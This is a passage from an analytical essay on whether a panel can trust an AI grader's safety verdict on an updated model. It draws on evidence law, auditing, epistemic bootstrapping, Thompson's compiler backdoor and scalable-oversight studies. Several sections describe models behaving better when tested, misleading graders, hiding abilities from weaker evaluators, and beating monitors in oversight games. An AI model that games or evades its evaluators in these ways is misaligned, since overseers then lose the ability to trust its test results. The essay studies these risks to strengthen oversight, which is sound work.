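American judges have a procedure for this kind of vetting. In Daubert v Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to examine an expert's method before letting the jury hear the opinion. It suggested five factors to consider, none decisive on its own: whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, what standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it.

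A grader could do well on some of these criteria, since engineers can test it, measure its error rate and hold its instructions fixed. Outside review is less common when a developer builds the grader for its own use. General acceptance is hard to interpret, because developers may have adopted AI grading for its speed as much as its accuracy.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an expert to show that the testimony will probably help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the 2023 amendment wrote the standard of proof into the rule partly because many courts had treated these requirements as matters for the jury to weigh. The amendment also covers the opinion itself, so even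 an expert with a sound method may not claim more than the method supports. Under that rule, an expert could report that the grader flagged no dangerous transcripts but would need more evidence to claim that the updated model was safe.

The timing of the vetting also matters. A judge normally vets an expert before the jury hears the opinion, and the party offering the opinion has to prove that it is reliable. The invented panel learns the result and hears about the grader at the same meeting, from the developer that wants the update. A panel that likes the result may then be reluctant to reject the grader. Someone independent could vet the grader before it reads any transcripts.

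Rule 703 lets an expert rely on other people's data, even inadmissible data, if experts in the field would reasonably rely on data of that kind. But the expert must do more than pass on someone else's conclusion. In Dura Automotive Systems v CTS (2002), a hydrologist who was not an expert in groundwater modelling based his opinion on computer models that other consultants had run. The appeals court upheld the exclusion of his testimony, and Judge Richard Posner wrote that a scientist may not be the "mouthpiece" of a scientist in a different specialty. An engineer who merely relays the grader's pass rate, as Van Gorkom relayed a price, would fail this test.

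Criminal trials have a stricter rule. In Smith v Arizona (2024), the Supreme Court held that a forensic expert may not give the jury certain statements by an absent analyst as the basis for an opinion, because the defendant cannot question the analyst. Furman reports that lower courts disagree about whether the expert may still rely on the analyst's report without disclosing it, and that his committee has put off any change to Rule 703. This constitutional right does not apply to the panel, which is not trying a defendant, but the panel can ask the presenting engineer to bring whoever tested the grader.

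Judges have already applied these rules to human experts who used AI. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules collected several cases. In Matter of Weber (2024), a New York court rejected a damages calculation that an expert had cross-checked with Microsoft Copilot. The expert could not remember his prompt or explain how Copilot worked, and when the court tried a prompt several times, it got a different figure each time. In Jackson v NuVasive (2025), a federal court excluded an expert who had used a commercial tool's patent scores but could not explain how the tool calculated them.

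In Ferlito v Harbor Freight (2025), by contrast, an engineer concluded that a tool for splitting wood was defective, then asked ChatGPT to confirm his view. The judge admitted his testimony because it rested on his own analysis and decades of experience. The panel has no analysis of its own, so it cannot use this defence or the Cartagena judge's.

### The proposed rule on machine evidence

All of these rules apply to human experts, but American law has a gap when someone with no expertise presents a machine's conclusion directly. In an abstract reproduced in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, the evidence scholar Jeffrey Bellin notes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

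The Advisory Committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements if that rule would have applied to a witness giving the same conclusion. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Justice Department opposed, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

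The public comments were mostly critical. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules counted 59, of which three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many people thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation pointed out that the term, taken literally, covers a computer printout (WLF, 2026). The National Law Review reports that a group representing plaintiffs' lawyers feared for routine evidence such as surveillance footage, and that others worried about the cost of hiring technical experts. Some critics feared instead that the rule would make it easier to use AI evidence without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation".

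The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026 but did not put it forward. The revised draft covers only artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. An expert must normally explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, except in unusual cases where other proof is enough. Furman says the committee wanted to hear from technology experts before proceeding. It did so on 15 October, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panelists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) already put any version more than three years from taking effect.

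Although the draft may never become law, its explanatory note is useful to a panel. The note tells judges to ask:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce its output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it
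- whether the opposing side knows enough about how it works

The note also says that a court should usually reject a process nobody can explain, but that an expert can overcome this by showing how the system was trained and that validation studies found few errors. This is close to the fourth view, because a low measured error rate can make up for a missing explanation.

Bellin prefers to extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, but some AI statements would still be admissible, as some human hearsay is. Furman's committee thought hearsay law a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's approach would at least make the panel notice how indirect its evidence is, since the summary relays the grader's report of what the updated model did. Canada may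 act sooner, as Ontario's civil rules committee has proposed that parties disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts they used, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

### Deferring to an expert or learning from one

An expert's reliability does not settle how jurors should use the testimony. In *The Common Law Theory of Experts: Deference or Education?* (1993), the American legal scholars Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller distinguished between educating jurors, so that they understand the evidence and draw their own conclusion, and asking them to accept a conclusion they do not understand. They thought education better fitted the ideal of a trial, in which jurors decide by reasoning about the evidence.

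The members of the hypothetical panel deferred to the grader. They read that the updated model had passed, but could not have explained why any particular transcript passed. An engineer could have educated them by showing them ten transcripts the grader flagged as dangerous, ten it narrowly passed, and the rule separating the two groups. The members might then have disagreed with the rule, for example because it classed a lie as harmless whenever it did not affect the task.

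The panel may learn from twenty transcripts how the grader applies its criteria, but not how it handled the other 9,980. Even a well-educated panel will therefore defer to the grader on most of the grades. But if the panel learns how the grader works and how often it fails, it can choose where to defer. Jurors do something similar with DNA evidence when they learn what a match means without repeating the laboratory work.

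Supporters of the second view, that the approver must weigh the matter personally, might accept this as enough, but Hardwig would probably doubt that laypeople can assess a technical test well enough to overrule it. They disagree less if the panel uses its understanding to ask questions and send the report back, and leaves the regrading to people who know how to do it.

### Using another's work while keeping responsibility

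Auditors have detailed rules for relying on specialists, such as an actuary who values a pension scheme or a geologist who estimates the ore in a mine. International Standard on Auditing 620 allows auditors to accept a specialist's findings, but they remain solely responsible for the audit opinion. They must consider whether the specialist is competent, capable and objective. They must also examine important assumptions and methods, check that significant source data are relevant, complete and accurate, and compare the findings with other evidence. The American standard, AS 1210, is similar and requires more work from the auditor if the specialist's ties to the company affect their objectivity.

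These standards require more than company law, which protects directors who choose an expert carefully and rely on the advice in good faith. An auditor with a well-chosen actuary must still look at the pension data. Under an equivalent rule, the panel would have to check that the 10,000 transcripts came from the right version of the model and covered the developer's planned uses, even if it accepted every grade. This is probably the most useful rule to borrow from auditing, because even a perfectly accurate grader cannot correct for transcripts from the wrong tests.

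The auditing analogy is also weaker because AI evaluators have no profession comparable to that of actuaries. An auditor can check an actuary's work against published professional standards and other actuaries' estimates, but the panel may have to decide for itself what competent grading looks like.

Environmental law has dealt more directly with assessments by an interested party. The Power Authority of the State of New York wanted to build a high-voltage line through Greene County and needed approval from the Federal Power Commission. The Commission used the applicant's environmental statement instead of having its staff write one. In Greene County Planning Board v Federal Power Commission (1972), a federal appeals court held that the Commission had abdicated a significant part of its responsibility. The judges worried that an applicant's statement would rest on self-serving assumptions.

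Congress has since given applicants a larger role. A 2023 amendment to the National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to have procedures that let a project's sponsor prepare the environmental document under the agency's supervision. The agency must still evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for its contents. An interested party may therefore do the work if the decision-maker supervises it, can find its mistakes and takes responsibility for the result.

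An AI developer could easily meet the first half of that rule by running the tests itself. The second half requires a panel with its own technical staff and access to the model, so that it can rerun some tests and add others. If the panel's members are the developer's own employees, the applicant and the agency are effectively the same organisation, and nobody outside the company could notice a self-serving assumption.

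### Witnesses and instruments

A human expert offers protections that an AI evaluator may lack. A lawyer can cross-examine the expert, a professional body can withdraw a licence, an injured client can sue, and colleagues may remember how the expert performed in comparable cases. Experts who want to protect their reputation have reason to admit doubt before someone else exposes it. An AI evaluator has no career to lose, and its developer may replace it with a newer version before it has built a track record.

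Defenders of the fourth view reply that instruments lack most of these protections too. Nobody licenses a thermometer or sues a breath-alcohol analyser, but courts admit their readings once somebody has shown that they work. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued that courts should test some machine outputs for credibility much as they test human witnesses, because a machine's design can hide mistakes, false assumptions or deliberate falsehoods. The safeguards she proposed for machines include giving the opposing side access to the system before trial, disclosing its earlier outputs, and testing it under different conditions. She has since influenced the debate on Rule 707, where she suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360.

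Roth's work supports the reply only in part. It shows that a source can be trustworthy without a licence or a conscience, but she also criticised courts for admitting machine conclusions too easily. Her safeguards would require far more vetting than the invented panel received.

Engineers can test a grader in ways that a lawyer cannot test a human witness, who would remember earlier questions and try to be consistent. They can give the grader the same transcript 100 times, change one sentence, or remove the name of the model that wrote it, and see whether the grade changes. These experiments could replace much of what cross-examination provides, if the developer lets outsiders run them. Liability can also be replaced, because the law can make the developer pay for harm that a faulty grader failed to catch.

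The comparison with instruments is weakest where the thing being measured can affect the reading. A thermometer's presence doesn't change the temperature of a room, but an AI model may behave better when it detects a test, and may write text that misleads the grader. A grader validated on last year's models could therefore fail on a more capable one. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of a system that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. It would have passed any validation test that used similar pictures, but failed on a wolf in the snow.

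The panel would therefore need evidence that the grader works on the updated model. Confirming 300 dangerous transcripts by hand, at three minutes each, would take only 15 hours. It would be harder to find 300 that resemble what the updated model might do, including kinds of misconduct that nobody has seen yet.

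## The objection that AI evaluators vouch for one another

Checking a grader by hand takes skilled people and a lot of time, so a developer may have another AI system check it instead. The vetting that the fourth view depends on then consists of more AI evaluation. Critics object that this makes the panel's chain of trust longer without giving it anywhere to end. If evaluator A is the grader in the invented case, the argument runs like this:

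1. The approver trusts evaluator A because evaluator B validated it.
2. Evaluator C, or an earlier version of B, validated B.
3. Nobody ever verified any link in this chain without AI.
4. Trust in a chain of AI evaluators has an established basis only if somebody verified part of it without AI.
5. So the approver's trust has no established basis.

Premise 4 often goes unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

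People who think an accountable person's approval is enough can accept the whole argument, because they care who answers for the update, not how well founded the panel's trust was. Those who want approvers to weigh the matter personally would have the members read enough transcripts to form their own view of A, which would make premise 1 false. Supporters of set conditions or vetted sources would deny premise 3 wherever engineers had compared the grader's results with people's. A developer whose separately built evaluators all grade the same transcripts could deny premise 2, since none of them depends on another for its validation. Some philosophers deny premise 4.

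Premise 3 is a factual claim that does not hold for some published work. In Chen and colleagues' study of automated researchers, people had validated the benchmarks. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a pipeline that first tests whether human experts apply a standard consistently, then whether an AI judge reproduces their decisions on cases set aside for that test.

Other links look weaker. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post, reports that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing that same model, and that the company acknowledged a misaligned model could influence its own measurement this way. Another post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, objects that a later model's evaluators came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The objection is therefore strongest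 against particular links, and a panel can ask about each one.

### A gauge that certifies its own accuracy

Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* retells the philosophical version of the problem, an example that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. Roxanne relies on her car's petrol gauge. The gauge is reliable, but she has never checked it and has no evidence either way. One day it reads full, so she believes that the tank is full. She can also see that the gauge reads full, so she concludes that this reading is correct. The next day it reads a quarter, and she reasons the same way. After ten days she has recorded ten correct readings and no mistakes, and she infers that the gauge is reliable.

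Something has clearly gone wrong, because a gauge stuck on "full" would have had the same perfect score. Philosophers call this reasoning bootstrapping. In *Bootstrap and rollback*, Kallestrup (2012) credits Vogel and Stewart Cohen, both writing in 2002, with using it against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On that theory, each of Roxanne's beliefs about the tank is justified, and it is hard to explain why she can't combine them to conclude that the gauge is reliable.

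Suppose evaluator B is an earlier version of A, and the two agree on 990 of 1,000 transcripts. They will agree if both recognise deception, but also if both miss the same kind of deception. The comparison is slightly better than Roxanne's, since the two versions could have disagreed, and a large disagreement would have revealed a problem. But it provides little evidence about the faults they share.

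Tests can lose their value in a similar way when developers train against them. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* makes this complaint about Anthropic's account of testing Claude 4. The company ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model and used the results to steer its training. If Anthropic keeps training the model until it passes most of the tests, the released model will pass most of them whether or not the underlying fault is gone.

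*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) gave the general defect its name. An argument is epistemically circular if it supports trust in a source with evidence from that same source. In Alston's example, someone lists many beliefs based on sight, reports that 97 per cent were true, and concludes that sight is reliable. The conclusion isn't among the premises, so this differs from simply assuming what one wants to prove. But somebody had to use sight to check those beliefs, such as the belief that there was a goldfinch outside the window.

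Alston argued that people can be justified in believing what they see without first proving that sight is reliable, as long as they have no strong reason for doubt. They can then use those beliefs as evidence that sight is reliable. This is a reason to deny premise 4, because a source could provide justified beliefs before anybody had verified it.

Philosophers still disagree about how much bootstrapping to rule out. Kallestrup thinks that recent attempts to defend knowledge gained by bootstrapping fail, while Douven and Kelp (2013) consider a blanket ban unwarranted and propose modest restrictions instead in *Proper bootstrapping*.

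Alston conceded that a circular argument cannot rationally persuade someone who really doubts the source, because that person will not accept evidence that depends on it. This limits how much his leniency helps the panel. Rules requiring human approval exist largely because people doubt that AI systems can safely approve each other, and further AI evaluation gives those people no evidence they can accept.

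### A compiler that hid its own flaw

In a well-known case from computer security, a flaw survived by controlling the tool people would use to look for it. Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), described an attack through a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the binary code a computer runs. The C compiler was itself written in C, so each version compiled the next.

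Thompson first altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password known only to him. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled its own source code. After compiling this once, he could delete both alterations from the source code, and every compiler built with the altered one would still contain them. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification" protects people who run code they can't trust.

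A grader that helps train or validate its successor could pass on a defect in much the same way, while the people who read its written instructions find nothing wrong. Training copies behaviour much less exactly than a compiler copies code, so the defect might fade. But this can happen without an attacker, because a grader can also pass on an ordinary blind spot.

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gave a partial answer. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting compiler should behave like the suspect one, although its binary will differ. The tester then uses it to compile the same source again. If the source accurately describes the suspect compiler, the final binary should match the suspect one bit for bit. Wheeler demonstrated the method on tcc, a small C compiler.

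The method assumes that the second compiler doesn't contain hidden code that would affect this test in the same way. That compiler may still be slow, or even malicious in some unrelated respect. Wheeler allowed testers to use an older version of the suspect compiler, but considered this a weaker test, since an attacker might have corrupted their common ancestor. Validating an evaluator with its own earlier version has the same weakness. Wheeler also warned that testers who examine only the first and last versions will miss flaws that appear in one intermediate version and vanish from the source of the next. A developer should likewise not assume that a grader it validated three versions ago is still sound.

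Wheeler's method proves only that the binary matches the source, which may itself contain flaws. An AI evaluator has no such source, because nobody has written down what a neural network will do in a form that a second tool could rebuild exactly. Two honest graders will also disagree about some transcripts, so a mismatch between them is much harder to interpret than a mismatch between binaries.

The analogy also fails for older tools. Wheeler liked old compilers because an attacker was unlikely to have prepared them for a program that did not yet exist, and their slowness did not matter. An old AI evaluator offers similar protection, but it may be too weak to understand what the new model is doing.

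Wheeler wrote that nobody had detected Thompson's attack, but *Trusting Trust*, a set of programming notes, reports that somebody noticed the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. That person then accidentally removed the flaw by rebuilding the compiler from lower-level code. If the story is right, the clue was the compiler's file size, which the attack had not disguised.

### How mistakes add up along a chain

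Even a chain with a sound starting point loses reliability as it gets longer. Suppose five AI systems in turn write the tests, grade the transcripts, review the grades, summarise them and recommend a decision. Each passes on a sound verdict with probability 0.95, their failures are independent, and nothing later corrects a mistake. The chain then delivers a sound verdict with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

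According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a chain of n links succeeds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ if each link fails independently with probability at most ε. For a five-link chain to be 95 per cent reliable, each link would need to be about 99 per cent reliable. If each link were only 95 per cent reliable, a developer who could tolerate a 10 per cent chance of failure could use only two links.

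Pipelines fail much less often when mistakes can be corrected. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) simulates pipelines with assumed error rates. Without correction, 10 per cent of one-step pipelines fail, as do 45 per cent of five-step pipelines and 91 per cent of twenty-step pipelines. When several validators check the work and the system can recover from the mistakes they find, the figures fall to 1.6, 8 and 32 per cent. A developer with a five-step pipeline might gain more from catching mistakes than from a slightly better grader.

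Shared blind spots make this calculation harder to interpret. If all five links always failed on the same cases, the chain would be as reliable as a single link, 0.95. That looks better than if the links failed independently, but the reviewer would never catch the grader's mistakes, so the review would add nothing.

The regress objection is more serious than the loss from 0.95 to 0.77, because it casts doubt on how the 0.95 was obtained. If nobody checked any link without AI, the true figure for each link could be 0.6, and the panel could not tell. The chain would then be right only about 8 per cent of the time.

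### A check that people can make

The most direct way to end the regress is to check the grader independently, for example by comparing its labels with those of experts who had no AI help. This shows how accurate the grader is on the kind of transcripts that were checked.

How much comfort it gives depends on the pass mark. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* treats an F1 score above 0.70 as evidence of successful calibration. F1 combines the share of real cases that the judge catches (recall) with the share of its warnings that are right (precision):

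F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge that scores 0.70 on both precision and recall has an F1 of 0.70 and misses three in ten real cases. That may be fine for everyday editorial work, but the panel would want higher recall and could accept more false alarms to get it.

The human labels are also less reliable than they look. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, found that its AI judge agreed with the consensus of human raters at a kappa of 0.78, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The raters agreed with each other much less. So when people disagree about what counts as sycophancy, matching the consensus partly means matching a majority opinion. Checking the judge against that opinion still ends the regress, because the opinion is human, but it can't make the judge's grades more certain than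 the human labels.

Engineers can avoid some of this by planting the fault themselves. If they train a model to leak passwords and the grader passes it, they know the grader was wrong without relying on anyone's opinion. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, though, so a good result could overstate the grader's accuracy.

Both kinds of check fail when people cannot recognise the danger. An expert may be unable to tell whether 50,000 lines of a model's code contain a subtle weakness. If the expert asks another AI system for help, the label no longer comes from outside the chain of AI evaluators.

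### Agreement among separately built evaluators

A developer could instead have several evaluators examine the same model and treat agreement as support. If their errors are independent, this works extremely well. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* gives a formula for the chance that every one of K validators misses a fault, where p is the chance that any one of them misses it and ρ measures how far their misses coincide:

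chance that all miss = pᴷ + ρ(p − pᴷ)

If three validators each miss a fault 20 per cent of the time and their misses are independent, all three miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time. If their misses always coincide, that rises to 20 per cent, and the second and third validators add nothing. If the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.3, all three miss the fault about 6.6 per cent of the time, and two more validators lower that only to about 6.0 per cent. Beyond a certain point, a developer gains much more from a different sort of evaluator than from another of the same sort.

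*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without using probabilities. It describes an evaluator by the pairs of inputs it can tell apart. Adding an evaluator improves the group only if it can tell apart two inputs that no existing member can, and a weaker evaluator may do this for a pair that the stronger ones miss.

When AI evaluators agree, their verdict is probably not just one evaluator's mistake. They could still all make the same mistake, even if they were built separately, since developers may train on similar data. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) concludes that combining several AI judges, calibrating them and anchoring them to reference answers "only partially" reduce the circularity of models grading models. Alston had made the same point about people, noting that asking a friend to look for the goldfinch too hardly helps someone who doubts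 that eyesight is reliable.

### A record against known outcomes

The panel might also trust a grader because its past verdicts proved right, as Goldman's novice trusts an astronomer after a predicted eclipse occurs. Suppose the grader passed 20 models, people used them for a year, and serious trouble appeared only in the two it had flagged as risky. This is better evidence than agreement among graders, because it depends on what happened when people used the models.

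Someone still has to find out whether a released model caused trouble. If an AI monitor does this and shares the grader's blind spots, the record has the same problem as Roxanne's notebook. A model whose faults nobody noticed also goes into the record as a correct pass.

The record is least useful when the newest system is more capable than any of the 20 models, which is also when approvers need it most. Past success shows that weaker models could not fool the grader. Mahran's theory explains why a pass by the newest system may be much weaker evidence. Suppose an examiner who cannot tell red from green tests people by having them sort coloured cards. A person with normal sight can sort the cards just as the examiner would, and the examiner will never know that this person sees more. A person who can't tell light from dark will fail, because nobody can fake a distinction they do not perceive.

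In Mahran's terms, a test establishes a floor, but not a ceiling, on what a model can distinguish. Testing the model harder doesn't help, because the limit lies in the evaluator. A pass from an evaluator that is too weak also looks the same as a pass from an adequate one, so the evaluator's record can stay perfect after that record has stopped being informative.

The theory describes what could happen if a model knew how its evaluator perceives things and chose to hide its abilities. It doesn't show that any particular model does this. But a developer who argues from test results alone that a model lacks a dangerous ability has to assume that the model cooperated with the test. Human evaluators face the same limit, so replacing the AI grader with people would not remove it.

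### Methods that start from human judgment

Researchers in the field of scalable oversight have designed ways to extend human judgment to systems that people cannot check directly. Two of the main proposals, both from 2018, try to put a human at the end of the regress of AI evaluators.

In recursive reward modelling, a model learns to predict which outputs people would approve of, and its predictions are used to score other systems during training. Those systems help people evaluate harder tasks, these evaluations provide the data for the next model, and the process repeats. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the hierarchy as "ultimately grounded in human judgement". The method assumes that people judge the easiest tasks well and that each level can evaluate the next without adding too many mistakes. The chain calculation applies again to the second assumption. Having a human at the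 bottom answers premise 3, but it doesn't show that the top of a tall hierarchy is reliable.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human picks the winner. The judge has to assess the arguments but need not be able to solve the problem. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) identifies the underlying assumption that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood. The judge must also be able to recognise the better argument. Theorists have proved that some versions of debate favour the truth under idealised conditions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists more recent work on whether this still holds when a debater makes an argument too tangled for anyone to find the flaw.

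Debate does seem better than what the invented panel received. In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer and the judge can only question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and judges were less accurate than they were under debate. When the consultants were human, many of the mistakes arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. The panel received one report with one recommendation, so its position was closer to consultancy.

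Developers may not be doing this yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production.

### How well weaker systems oversee stronger ones

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on the problem. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or control a "Houdini":

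- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer.
- In Debate, a judge tries to pick the right answer after two models argue.
- In Backdoor Code, a model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping its developer.

They rated each model separately in each role on the Elo scale used in chess. A Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H with probability

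1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so a Guard 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. They then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, using scores from a public site where people vote for the better of two answers.

The games differed a lot. In Debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters did not, which is encouraging. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attackers more than the inspectors, because more capable attackers were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked. Once they had one, they were no better at fooling the inspectors than less capable attackers were.

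Engels and colleagues used the results to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed. A trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. Shorter steps are each more likely to succeed, but more of them are needed. If the Guard would have a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and the final model is 400 points more able than the first, a single step succeeds half the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76 per cent of the time each, or 58 per cent together, and four steps of 100 points succeed 52 per cent of the time together. If the Guard has no such advantage, a single step is best, but it succeeds only 9 per cent of the time.

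Using the best number of steps for each game, they estimated these success rates for a target 400 points more able than the first overseer:

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% (a judge who guesses scores 50%) |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap grows. Debate has by far the highest rate, but it is barely better than a coin toss. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a similar pattern from a 2024 study, in which weak models could judge strong ones in some settings but not when the gap was too large.

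These numbers are poor forecasts for a real approval. The team observed only single steps and calculated the results for longer chains from fitted lines, and real steps may not be independent. The models, which included GPT-4o, are old, and they were deceptive only because the researchers told them to be. Everybody also finds out who the killer was at the end of a Mafia game, so a panel could learn from a failed game in a way it couldn't from a failed safety test. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a chain is safe just because each overseer is only a little weaker than the system it oversees.

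Engels and colleagues also point out that the risk recurs with every generation. If each new round of oversight has a 10 per cent chance of failing irreversibly, the chance of getting through seven rounds is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. The panel might reasonably approve each update on its own and still oversee a programme that was more likely than not to fail.

### Whether human accreditation is any better

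Defenders of AI evaluation can reply that people vouch for one another too. Examiners license doctors, earlier examiners licensed those examiners, and the first examiners had no licence. Alston's argument strengthens this reply. Anyone who tries to defend every source of belief with evidence that they have also defended will either go on for ever or return to a source they have already used. If grounds for trust always required outside verification, nobody would have grounds to trust anything, including their own eyes.

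That is a good objection to premise 4 as a general rule about knowledge, but Alston also gives a reason to apply the premise to AI evaluators. He called a source basic if any good argument for its reliability has to use evidence from that source. Sight and memory are probably basic, so it makes little sense to demand an outside check on all such sources at once. An AI grader isn't basic as long as people can read a transcript, run a program or see what a released model did. Asking for an outside check is reasonable when one is available, and a developer can't justify skipping it on the grounds that nobody can prove sight is reliable without relying on sight.

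Human accreditation also has outside checks. If an examining board licensed bad surgeons, more of their patients would die, and people could discover this without consulting the board. A profession whose members only certified one another, and produced no results that outsiders could see, would deserve the same suspicion as evaluators A, B and C. An AI grader would deserve more trust than that profession if it had a long record of verdicts that people had confirmed.

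The comparison with doctors weakens as AI systems improve. A medical board rarely examines a candidate far more able than every examiner, but a panel may soon have to judge a model whose work no person can follow. For that work, AI evaluation would be basic in Alston's sense, because only more AI evaluation could support its reliability. On his account, the panel might still be justified in trusting the evaluators if they were reliable, but it could not show this to a regulator who doubted them.

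## Whether approvers can catch errors in AI assessments

A chain of AI evaluators would be less worrying if the person at the end of it could recognise a bad assessment. Anyone who wants the law to set conditions for human involvement has to assume that approvers can do this, because time, access and authority would help little if approvers still missed the mistakes. If they did miss them, the panel's sign-off would show who is responsible for the update but add little judgment.

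Most experiments on whether people catch errors in AI assessments involve doctors, paid raters or reviewers of research papers, so their results apply only roughly to a panel approving an AI model.

### How researchers measure automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in medicine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related problem called approval fatigue, in which people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions stop paying close attention to them.

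To measure the bias, researchers need to know how people decide with correct advice, with wrong advice and with no advice. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, a trial from 2021, shows why the last condition matters. Doctors diagnosed written cases, some with an AI-generated list of possible diagnoses and some without. Their accuracy was:

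| Cases | Doctors with the AI list | Doctors without it |
|---|---|---|
| The list included the right diagnosis | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| The list left it out | 30.7% | 38.6% |

A good list from the AI seems to have helped doctors by about 11 percentage points and a bad one to have hurt them by about 8, although neither difference was statistically significant. The cases with bad lists were harder for the doctors as well as for the AI, and even doctors without a list did 34 points worse on them. Doctors with a list did 53 points worse on those cases, but attributing all of that gap to automation bias would overstate its effect.

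Other studies found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so part of each drop may be the loss of useful help. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below what people achieved without advice.

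The same review reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify. This is a risk for the panel, whose members would need weeks to verify the grades behind their 12-page report.

### What 106 experiments found

Before language models became common in such research, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare results on different scales, the team used Hedges' g, which is roughly

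g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 puts the average combined score at about the 41st percentile of the better solo performer's scores.

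The results varied a lot with the task. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). They seemed to do better when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but that gain could have been due to chance. Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more than the task. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

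Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from one earlier study. People identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were correct 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but the two together scored 69 per cent, lower than the AI alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

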